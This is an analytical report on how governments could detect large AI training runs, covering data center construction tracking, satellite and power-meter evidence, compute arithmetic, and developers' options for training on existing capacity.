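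The largest correction was at Prometheus, where Meta houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents. Around June 2026, Epoch AI listed the site as reaching 760,000 H100e on 28 May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, puts the figure for that period at 419,000 and projects that the site will pass 760,000 at the end of November. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents but not from the two beside them. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished, but their gas power plants were not yet ready.

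SynMax forecasts when construction will end, which the company says is usually close to when operation starts. That may be true of ordinary data centers with a working grid connection. But at Prometheus, some tents that looked complete in August did not get power for about three months, and six of them may not get it until July 2028.

Smaller sites show the same pattern. DataOne planned to open the first 25 MW of its New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in July 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the outer building went up very quickly but that the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. The first 25 MW opened around October. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of the year, but the site still had only roughly 25 MW by then.

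Company statements can be wrong about the present as well as the future. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when a satellite image showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. But Oracle's post about Abilene was more accurate than the satellite estimate. Musk was claiming a record, whereas Oracle had little reason to understate its progress. A regulator can reasonably give more weight to unflattering company statements.

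### Early traces and reliable traces

Announcements and grid requests come first, often years ahead, and many lead to nothing. Like the speculative requests in the Texas queue, an announcement can come before the developer has a customer, permits or power. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis saw no physical progress in satellite images and found no news since the announcement.

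Cleared land is much better evidence that a project is real, because the developer has started spending money on the site. SynMax treats it as the earliest reliable sign and counted just under 35 GW of projects that cleared land after April 2025. But SynMax doesn't give the share of cleared sites that become working data centers, so its case for relying on this sign rests mostly on common sense.

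The date when land clearing starts is a poor guide to when a data center will open. At Colossus 2, the first 278,000 H100e of computing capacity came online less than eight months after clearing began, partly because the site already had a building. New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months to open their first buildings, and Fayetteville took 30. A government that noticed each site on the first day of clearing and needed nine months to respond would have had 21 months to spare at Fayetteville and about seven at New Carlisle and Abilene, but would have been more than a month late at Colossus 2.

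Construction can also start long before a site has a way to get power. Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was already under construction when Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because the campus depends on a new gas pipeline. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Those public filings were a better guide to the completion date than the cleared land or Oracle's own forecast.

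A regulator can make better forecasts by combining several kinds of evidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage when it has at least two of secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits, though they prefer to see all three. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are further evidence, because they require deposits.

SynMax's test shows that satellite images can help identify announced dates that are too early. The company uses past projects to calculate an earliest, a median and a latest date for each site. In 12 cases, totaling 2.2 GW, the reported opening date was before SynMax's earliest date. All but one of those projects, a 30 MW site, missed the reported date, by 282 days on average. In another 39 cases, the reported date fell between the earliest and median dates, and 31 of those projects missed it. Across the whole list, half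 of the capacity was late.

The satellite images were also useful for confirming dates. SynMax counts 7.5 GW with reported dates that looked early compared with its median, of which 5.2 GW was late. Subtracting these figures from the totals suggests that about 3.2 GW of the remaining 3.5 GW opened on time. This is good evidence that images can separate plausible dates from implausible ones less than ten months ahead, but weaker evidence of how well they work two years ahead, when a government would most like to know.

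### Late and early completion

When a site opens late, regulators get more time to prepare. The delay to DataOne's first opening, planned for July 2025, would have given them about three extra months. The delay to Khazna's site in Ajman would have given them more than a year.

Delays can leave officials less prepared, though. If 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 are late, 42 to 70 opening dates will pass with nothing to inspect. Officials who have prepared for several of these dates may take the next one less seriously, or stop checking a site that has already missed two. Their information about a site can also go out of date. The tenant may change, and a building that opens a year late may hold newer chips with much more computing power than the original plan implied.

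Errors in forecast opening dates are mostly manageable, because the government can recheck the site before anything irreversible happens. But if a site opens early, the company may start training before the government has finished preparing. Suppose a government needs nine months to prepare and aims to be ready on 1 October, the date it expects a site to open. If the site opens late, on the following 1 January, the government will have been ready for three months. If it opens early, on 1 July, the company can train for three months before the government can act.

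Early completion seems to be rare, but it does happen at the sites that matter most. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e on 1 July, and the site got there about two weeks sooner. In August, Epoch expected no further growth until late February 2027, but by late November it listed the site at 1,475,000 H100e, an increase of 363,000. xAI may have installed equipment early, or Epoch may have underestimated what was already there. Either way, a regulator relying on the August forecast would have expected no growth for another three months, and the increase was more than three times the computing power that xAI used to train Grok 4.

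If a site this large opened even slightly earlier than forecast, the difference could matter. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for Abilene, Colossus 2 could now complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about 13 days. It makes sense for a government to prepare for the earliest date a site could plausibly open and accept that its preparations will usually be finished too soon.

Allowing for early completion doesn't help with a site that isn't on the government's list. The 5.3 GW missing from IIR's list in September 2025 was running by the end of June 2026, less than ten months later. Many of those projects were probably under construction in September, and SynMax says it eventually monitored most of them. A government that relied on IIR's list, and added each project to its own list as soon as it appeared there, would have had less than ten months' notice of any of them. If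 the government needed nine months to respond, it would have had less than one month of usable warning.

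## Which training runs need new data centers

Even a complete list of construction sites wouldn't reveal a training run that uses chips the developer already has. Whether a run needs a new site depends mainly on the run's size, and a short calculation can estimate how large a site a run of a given size needs.

### From FLOP to chips

**chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)**

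Peak speed is how fast a chip calculates when it never has to wait. In practice it often waits for data from its own memory or from other chips, and *utilisation* is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves. An H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, needs

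10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 16,000 H100e.

The table gives the result for training runs of other sizes, including Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Power and cost are based on Abilene's ratios of 0.81 kilowatts of IT power and about $30,600 per H100e. The last two columns use Epoch AI's June 2026 data to show the number of sites with enough compute in operation on 11 June of each year.

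| Training run (FLOP) | H100e for 90 days | IT power | Cost of such a site | Sites large enough, June 2025 | Sites large enough, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,600 | 1.3 MW | $50 million | 15 | 39 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 16,000 | 13 MW | $500 million | 14 | 39 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 81,000 | 66 MW | $2.5 billion | 3 | 28 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 160,000 | 130 MW | $5 billion | 1 | 17 |
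| 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.6 million | 1,300 MW | $50 billion | 0 | 0 |

The counts for the smaller runs are almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI's map covers less than half of the world's AI compute and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The counts for larger runs could be too high or too low. Three of the 17 sites only slightly exceed the requirement for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and an eighteenth, Google's at Council Bluffs, Iowa, is almost exactly at it. Epoch AI also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

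### How the answer moves

The result depends heavily on three assumptions, none of which a regulator can check from outside. The next table shows how changing each assumption separately affects the result for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| Assumption | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 160,000 |
| 30 days | 490,000 |
| 180 days | 81,000 |
| 270 days | 54,000 |
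| 16-bit numbers | 320,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 220,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 130,000 |

A 30-day run using 16-bit numbers at 30 percent utilisation would need 1.3 million H100e. A 270-day run using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation would need 43,000, a thirtieth as many.

The earlier estimate that Abilene's first building would need five months for a training run the size of Grok 4's assumed 16-bit numbers and chips running at 30 percent of their peak speed. With 8-bit numbers and 40 percent, the run would take 58 days. That is probably closer to current practice, since 8-bit training seems to be common. But the 40 percent is only an assumption, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from the specification. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the numbers get half as long, so developers who learned to train with 4-bit numbers could halve the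 time again on chips that support them.

Whether a run needs a new data center depends most on its length, which the developer chooses. No existing site could complete 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days, though Colossus 2 could do it in 99. Over nine months, the same run needs about 540,000 H100e, and five existing sites have that many. A regulator looking for every site that could host a nine-month run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to consider every site with more than 5,400 H100e (about 4 MW).

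Training runs much longer than nine months are rarely worthwhile, because a company that waits for better chips and algorithms can overtake one that started early. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the longest worthwhile run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch also believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips to a run that has already started. A company could then start a run in the first finished building of a campus and expand into the others as they open.

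### Threshold runs and record runs

Legislators have set most of their thresholds at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a run of that size rarely needs a new data center. All 39 sites operating in Epoch's June data could host a run of either size. Colossus 2, which now has 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a day and 10<sup>25</sup> in two and a half hours. Developers are unlikely to train that quickly. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run lasting 90 days would use only about 1 percent of the site's computing capacity.

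Runs above the thresholds are also becoming common. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, counting only notable models that companies announce. A regulator who relied on data center construction to detect these runs would miss most of them.

Record runs are different, though nobody outside the companies knows how large the current record is. Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave a growth rate of fivefold a year for the largest runs in November. If they have kept growing at that rate since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and need about 810,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days.

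Only Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle have that much compute. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, with about 770,000 H100e each, would need five days longer. Colossus 2 was the first to reach that level, in mid-June 2026, and xAI had begun work on the site at the end of February 2025. A government that noticed the work immediately would have had 15 months' notice of a run this large. If it needed nine months to respond, that would have left six months of usable warning.

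Construction at Colossus 2 would not have given useful warning of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run, because at least 14 sites could already support one by June 2025, four months before the first chips at Colossus 2 were running.

### Why fewer runs need a new site each year

A 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will always need 16,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But as chips improve, the data center needed to hold that much computing power gets smaller and cheaper, and more companies already own one.

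Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Efficiency per watt matters more for anyone watching grid connections. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven. Power thus grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, so compute per megawatt at the largest sites grew about 1.4-fold a year.

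At that rate, a site for a 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need 92 MW of IT power in late 2027, compared with 130 MW now. By mid-2029 it would need less than 75 MW of facility power and would no longer count as a large load in Texas. A site for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 MW of facility power, which is already below both the Texas threshold and the 50 MW threshold that FERC has suggested.

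Some builders have less efficient chips. Huawei's site at Horinger uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100e, about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Abilene. It could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 18 days, but a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take six months. A Chinese developer limited to similar chips would therefore need a larger and more conspicuous site for the same run.

The world's stock of chips is growing faster than their efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that total AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Growth has since slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 2.6-fold over the previous year. Companies had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, so growth at that rate would bring the total to 53 million by the end of 2026. Adding up quarterly sales instead, assuming they grow 2.5-fold a year, gives about 50 million.

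A stock of 50 million H100e would be enough for about 3,000 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 300 of 10<sup>27</sup>. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP needs 160,000 H100e. Nvidia's A100 sales in the second quarter of 2022 totaled 71,000 H100e, so at that rate it would have taken more than half a year to sell enough chips for one such run. In late 2025, the world's chip companies sold 160,000 H100e in about four days.

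Better algorithms let a developer reach the same results with less calculation, though a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP still needs the same number of chips. This matters if a government uses FLOP as a stand-in for what a model can do. Epoch AI's median estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two years, or 18,000 H100e for 90 days.

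With two more years of gains in energy efficiency, those chips would draw about 7 MW, less than the capacity of two of the 5 MW halls that Khazna planned at Ajman. This forecast is rough because Epoch's interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 4,500 to 41,000 H100e. Even the largest figure is a quarter of what the developer needs today.

### Why record runs still need construction

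Record training runs have been growing fivefold a year, twice the rate for chip sales, so the largest run takes up a growing share of the world's compute. The 100,000 H100e used to train Grok 4 were 0.5 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the largest run in late 2027 to use 2.5 million H100e, which would be about 2 percent of the stock at that time if sales keep growing at their current rate.

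Training compute has also grown faster than the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as companies installed more and better chips. The more recent estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year for single sites is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

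Longer runs account for most of the difference between 3.3-fold and fivefold annual growth. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and 3.3 × 1.4 is about 4.6. But run length will probably stop growing once it reaches the limit of about nine months. Developers who want to keep the fivefold pace would then have to build faster or train across several sites. Building faster would make construction a better sign of record runs than it is now.

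If the trend continues, the largest training run would pass 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in spring 2027, which is the most that Colossus 2 can perform in 90 days. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site with meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, enough for 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

Plans for such sites can change a great deal in the meantime. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut its projection for the QTS campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The largest 90-day run the campus could hold fell by the same proportion, from 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

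All of this assumes that record runs keep growing fivefold a year, and there is some reason to doubt it. On that trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but Epoch AI knew of none that large. A company may have carried one out without announcing it, or companies may have found better uses for their chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that AI companies use a lot of their compute to experiment with different training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers these experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4's training used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

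A developer can spread experiments over many groups of chips, so a large research budget does not require one enormous site. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for a single enormous site. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is *inference*, the same kind of work as answering users' questions.

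During pretraining, the long stage before reinforcement learning, thousands of chips have to exchange results about once a second. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts at tasks can work more independently. They occasionally need updated copies of the model, but don't all have to wait for each other. A developer could therefore do part of this work at other sites, or on chips that serve users at busier hours.

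Chips are also improving especially fast at inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for the kind of inference AI agents need grew 4.6-fold over the past year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. If reinforcement learning benefits as much, developers can do considerably more of it without new buildings. A regulator looking for one record-size site will learn less if progress depends more on experiments and reinforcement learning.

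### What a finished building reveals

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much training a finished data center can do. A 90-day run at Abilene could not use much more than 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP unless it achieved better than 40 percent utilisation or used lower-precision numbers. Normal operation is likely to fall well below this limit. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

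An observer can't tell from a data center's building how its users divide the chips. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: its owner (now called SpaceXAI), Anthropic, and the coding company Cursor. If they shared the chips equally, each could perform 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A regulator who assumed that one developer had the whole site would then overestimate that developer's largest possible run there by a factor of three.

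Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many jobs in parallel. Even within one company, much of the capacity goes to other work. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, which develops Google's leading models, uses slightly under half of Google's compute.

Satellite images can show that a building is running, as Epoch AI found at Horinger, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, because the building would give off heat in the same way for either use.

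### Recognising training from the power supply

A power meter could help distinguish large training runs from inference. In *synchronous training*, the usual method for large runs, all the chips calculate at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Because the chips do this together, the power draw of the whole site rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no shared cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

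Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a regulator could recognise this rhythm from outside. They simulated the power draw of a data center running one dominant job, either training or inference, and eight smaller background jobs. In the simulation, a meter outside the operator's control measured only the total. A simple search for one fixed frequency works poorly, because a slow or overheated chip can delay all the others and change the length of the cycle. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts.

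The method identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second. It misclassified inference as training 1 percent of the time. Disguised runs were harder to identify from a few minutes of data, but a day of readings was enough to identify most of them.

These are good results for such a simple instrument. Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers had reached 97 percent accuracy with a probe on a chip's power cable. A regulator will rarely get that close to the hardware. A meter on the site's power supply is much easier to install and protect, although the regulator would still need a law or agreement that allows it.

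The study's main weakness is that all its data came from a model rather than a working data center. The method detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work can also produce. Each observation lasted five minutes, so at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a site that did only inference would set off about three false alarms a day unless the regulator combined many observations.

The simulated site also suited the method because the dominant job used 90 percent of the power available for AI work. At a site with several tenants, such as Colossus 2, a training run might use only a third. The rhythm could be fainter there, and reinforcement learning might not produce a clear one while the chips work on separate attempts.

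A regulator could use a meter to detect runs in existing buildings, which monitoring construction would never reveal, but only after the runs had started. Metering is more useful when the run is large compared with the site. If a developer used every chip at Colossus 2 and the regulator needed a full day of readings to recognise a run, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be finishing by then, while a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would have more than three months left.

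## Training on capacity that already exists

A developer can start a large training run without building a new site. It can move its own chips from other work, rent another company's, refit an older data center, convert a cryptocurrency mine, or link several sites for one run. The table compares these options with a new campus like Abilene, where the first building opened 16 months after land clearing began.

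| Option | Time until a run can start | Time saved | Main costs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move own chips | days or weeks | more than a year | lost revenue, delayed research | tighter limits on customers, or none |
| Rent | days for hundreds of chips, one to four months for a large lease | about a year | high rents | announcements, securities filings |
| Refit an older data center | several months to a year | four months to a year | displaced services, cooling, new chips | chip sales, permits, power upgrades |
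| Convert a mine | 13 to 16 months | up to three months of construction, plus years of waiting for the grid | new chips, cooling, networks | lease announcements, construction |
| Link several sites | weeks, if the network exists | more than a year | network links, spare capacity | new cable routes |

No company has published how long it takes to move chips between uses or to link existing sites, so those times are guesses.

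### Moving chips from other work

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI divided its compute that year about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, so roughly 60% went to research and training.

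The runs that produce released models take up a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its competitor MiniMax. For Z.ai and MiniMax, they compared the research spending each company disclosed when it went public with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later.

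Three companies are a small sample, and about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total comes from a rough estimate for a single model. The shares are also based on spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, most of these companies' research compute goes to something other than the runs a regulator would want to know about.

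Developers can therefore enlarge their biggest runs for a while without building faster. In 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated that giving training a larger share of compute could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a developer's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, the share going to its largest run has to rise about 1.9-fold a year to sustain fivefold growth. A share of 20 percent would become 38 percent after one year and 74 percent after two, and in the third year the run would need more compute than the developer has.

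A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, could keep enlarging its training runs for about seven years, but it would need a lot of new capacity to sustain that growth. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's, so developers may have used little of their reserve of existing capacity.

The need to serve customers limits how much compute a developer can move to training. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company ran short of chips, and its usage limits frustrated customers. A developer that took many chips from its customers would probably have to impose similar limits, which outsiders would notice within days. But Anthropic attributed its shortage to demand,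 so a regulator who took the limits as a sign of a huge training run would probably have been mistaken.

Some chips are also hard to reassign. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute is used to run its models inside the products of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A developer may not be able to use those chips for research. Variety in hardware is another obstacle. Meta (2025) reports that it adds five or six types a year, which makes it difficult to move work between machines.

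### Renting

Small reservations are filled quickly but provide too little compute for a large training run. According to Epoch AI, Google let a customer reserve at most 1,024 H100s in 2025. That many chips would perform only about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which is below the usual legal thresholds. Reservations may take longer to fill now, because demand has grown and rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

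For a larger run, a developer needs to lease much of a data center. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. The deal would give Anthropic access to more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

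A regulator who learned of the lease from this announcement would have had less than a month's notice. The terms became public on 20 May, when SpaceX filed documents for its sale of shares. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with capacity increasing during May and June. Anthropic was already starting to use the capacity by then, so the filing was useful for checking the size of the deal but came too late to serve as a warning. Two private companies with no plans to sell shares might not have published the terms at all.

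SpaceX's lease to Google gave more notice. SpaceX disclosed the lease in June and had until 30 September to deliver about 110,000 chips, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. That is three to four months, still much less than the nine months the government in the earlier example needed to respond.

Both tenants wanted the chips mainly to serve customers. Anthropic mentioned its subscribers, and Google described the lease as "bridge capacity" for its business product Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. But using rented chips to serve customers can free the tenant's other chips for training. A regulator can therefore learn more from the lease about the tenant's total compute than about what the rented building will be used for.

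Renting at this scale is expensive. Anthropic's lease covers about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. Three months of the lease cost $3.75 billion, or about $5.30 per chip per hour. Google pays about $11.50, possibly because it gets newer chips. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A developer might still pay Anthropic's rate to avoid waiting more than a year for its own site.

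Either side can also end these contracts with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take back about 435,000 chips for its own Grok models, though it would give up about $26 billion a year in rent. Because SpaceX now has public shareholders, it would probably have to tell them about such a loss, and a regulator might get up to three months' notice.

A developer could in principle rent from a large supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading labs at Google and Meta used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But owners use much of the rest for work they won't readily give up, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

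The share of compute available to rent may also shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If they started at 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. There would then be less for them to rent from others, but they would have far more compute of their own to move between uses.

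### Refitting older data centers

Meta has shown how quickly a company can turn ordinary data centers into an AI cluster. In late 2023 it built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power in one building. To build a much larger cluster, it emptied five data centers that were running its services, the first time it had ever done so. Within months, Meta installed 129,000 H100s there as a single cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster could complete a training run of 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, more than Grok 4 needed.

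The cluster drew 166 MW at the end of 2024, according to @Scale's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025), an article on Meta's infrastructure. That is about 33 MW for each of the five buildings. Meta's older buildings can supply 23 to 30 MW to their servers alone, so it probably needed little or no extra power. An analyst looking for grid requests, cleared land or new roofs would have found nothing. The best outside evidence would have been Meta's purchase of 129,000 chips, but that would not have shown where the chips were.

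Meta had to find room elsewhere for the services it displaced, which is easier for a company with many data centers than for one with a few. Meta's management software, for example, can automatically move suitable work between regions. A company that rents out its buildings would have to wait for its tenants to leave.

Newer chips are harder to install in older data centers because they produce more heat in less space, and many of these buildings have no pipes to bring cooling liquid to the racks. To run Nvidia's Blackwell chips in such buildings, Meta uses groups of six racks. The middle two together hold 72 chips and draw about 140 kilowatts, and the other four hold only equipment that cools the liquid with room air. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need around 550 of these groups, or 3,300 racks.

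This kind of refit is also hard to see from above. The heat still goes into the hall's air, so the building's existing cooling may be enough if its total power stays the same. Analysts are more likely to notice a refit that brings liquid cooling to the whole building, because the owner may have to install new chillers or cooling towers outside.

According to GlobeSt, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017, but in early 2025 Meta changed its plans and set out to increase the site's power from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW. The old site couldn't provide that much, so Meta combined existing buildings with space in other companies' data centers and weatherproof tents. Epoch AI estimates that the first converted building was running with 87,000 H100e by 14 October 2025, and that six buildings with 419,000 H100e were running by 18 January 2026.

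That was about a year after the change of course, for a cluster that could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Part of the speed came from work that Meta had started for other reasons. Builders began clearing land for two of the six buildings in April 2022, and at least one was still under construction in October 2025. Someone who spotted the site in 2022 would have had almost four years to watch it, but no reason to connect it with a large training run.

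Prometheus produced new evidence of construction after Meta changed its plans. City building permits for one row of tents show construction starting between April and August 2025, according to Baxtel's *Meta*. An official who recognised the project from the first permit would have had six months before the first building opened and nine before all six were running. A government that needed nine months to respond would have been ready just as the site reached 419,000 H100e.

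The gas plants gave clearer signs, but of capacity that came later. Outlines for turbines were visible in October 2025, seven turbines were in place by January 2026, and some of them were powering four tents by the end of August. The outlines therefore gave about ten months' notice of the tents, but by the end of August the six older buildings had been running for more than seven months.

### Converting cryptocurrency mines

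Cryptocurrency miners already have sites with large power connections, which are what AI companies find hardest to get. Cloud companies wait two to four years to connect a new data center, according to Finance Magnates' *Bitcoin Miners Are Becoming AI Infrastructure and the Market Is Repricing Them*. The article cites analysts' estimates that up to a fifth of the Bitcoin mining industry's power capacity could switch to AI and similar work by the end of 2027. Low Bitcoin prices have made switching more attractive. Ansari (2026) lists IREN, Riot, Core Scientific and TeraWulf among the miners that are doing so.

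A miner that converts its site into an AI data center keeps the land, the substation and the grid connection, and sometimes the buildings, but replaces most of the rest. Mining machines work independently and can stop at any time, so a mine needs much less networking, cooling and backup power than an AI data center.

In March 2025 Galaxy announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would lease 133 MW of IT power for 15 years at Galaxy's Helios campus in West Texas. Galaxy delivered the first hall in April 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Galaxy Targets Full 133 MW CoreWeave Delivery at Helios*, and announced by early July that it had completed the phase on schedule. The first hall took 13 months from the lease announcement and the last about 16, which is not much faster than the 16 months for the first building at Abilene.

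A comparison of the campus's first two phases suggests a larger saving. TheEnergyMag's *Galaxy Expands CoreWeave Deal, Accelerates Shift From Bitcoin Mining to AI Hosting* (2025) reports that CoreWeave took up an option on a 260 MW second phase in April 2025. The companies signed the lease in August. Galaxy is building this phase on undeveloped land and expects to deliver the first halls in the first half of 2027. That would be 17 to 22 months after the lease was signed, or four to nine months longer than the first hall of the converted mine took. The conversion may not explain the whole difference, since the second phase is twice as large and Galaxy may have wanted to finish the first before putting all its workers on the second.

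Most of the money goes into equipment that any AI data center would need. At Epoch AI's average cost of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networking for a 133 MW phase would cost about $3.5 billion. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that phase could hold about 164,000 H100e, just enough for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

Converted cryptocurrency mines give regulators fairly good notice, because many mining companies are publicly traded and want to tell shareholders about long leases. Someone who read about the first Helios lease in March 2025 had 13 months before the first hall was ready. If regulators took nine months to respond, four months of warning would remain. The announcement identified the site, the power and the tenant, CoreWeave, but not which of its customers might train a model there.

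*Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) reports that by 18 August 2026 publicly traded bitcoin miners had announced AI leases worth more than $114 billion, but only about a quarter of the leased capacity was running. Four leases signed in the previous six weeks made up about $44 billion of the total and will bring in no revenue before 2027. A government could use company announcements alone to list the sites that are not yet running, then ask each miner for its construction schedule.

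### Linking several sites

If no single site has enough free chips, a developer can split one run across several sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on chips in several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. Meta is adapting its software to train across data centers that are far apart, and it connects its buildings into regions and "megaregions" that form larger training clusters, according to @Scale.

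The usual method is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data. After each step, the sites combine their updates so that all copies stay the same. If the model has a trillion parameters and each site sends 16 bits per parameter, each site sends 16 terabits per step. The connection then has to carry about 16 terabits per second in each direction if a step takes one second, or 1.6 terabits per second if it takes ten.

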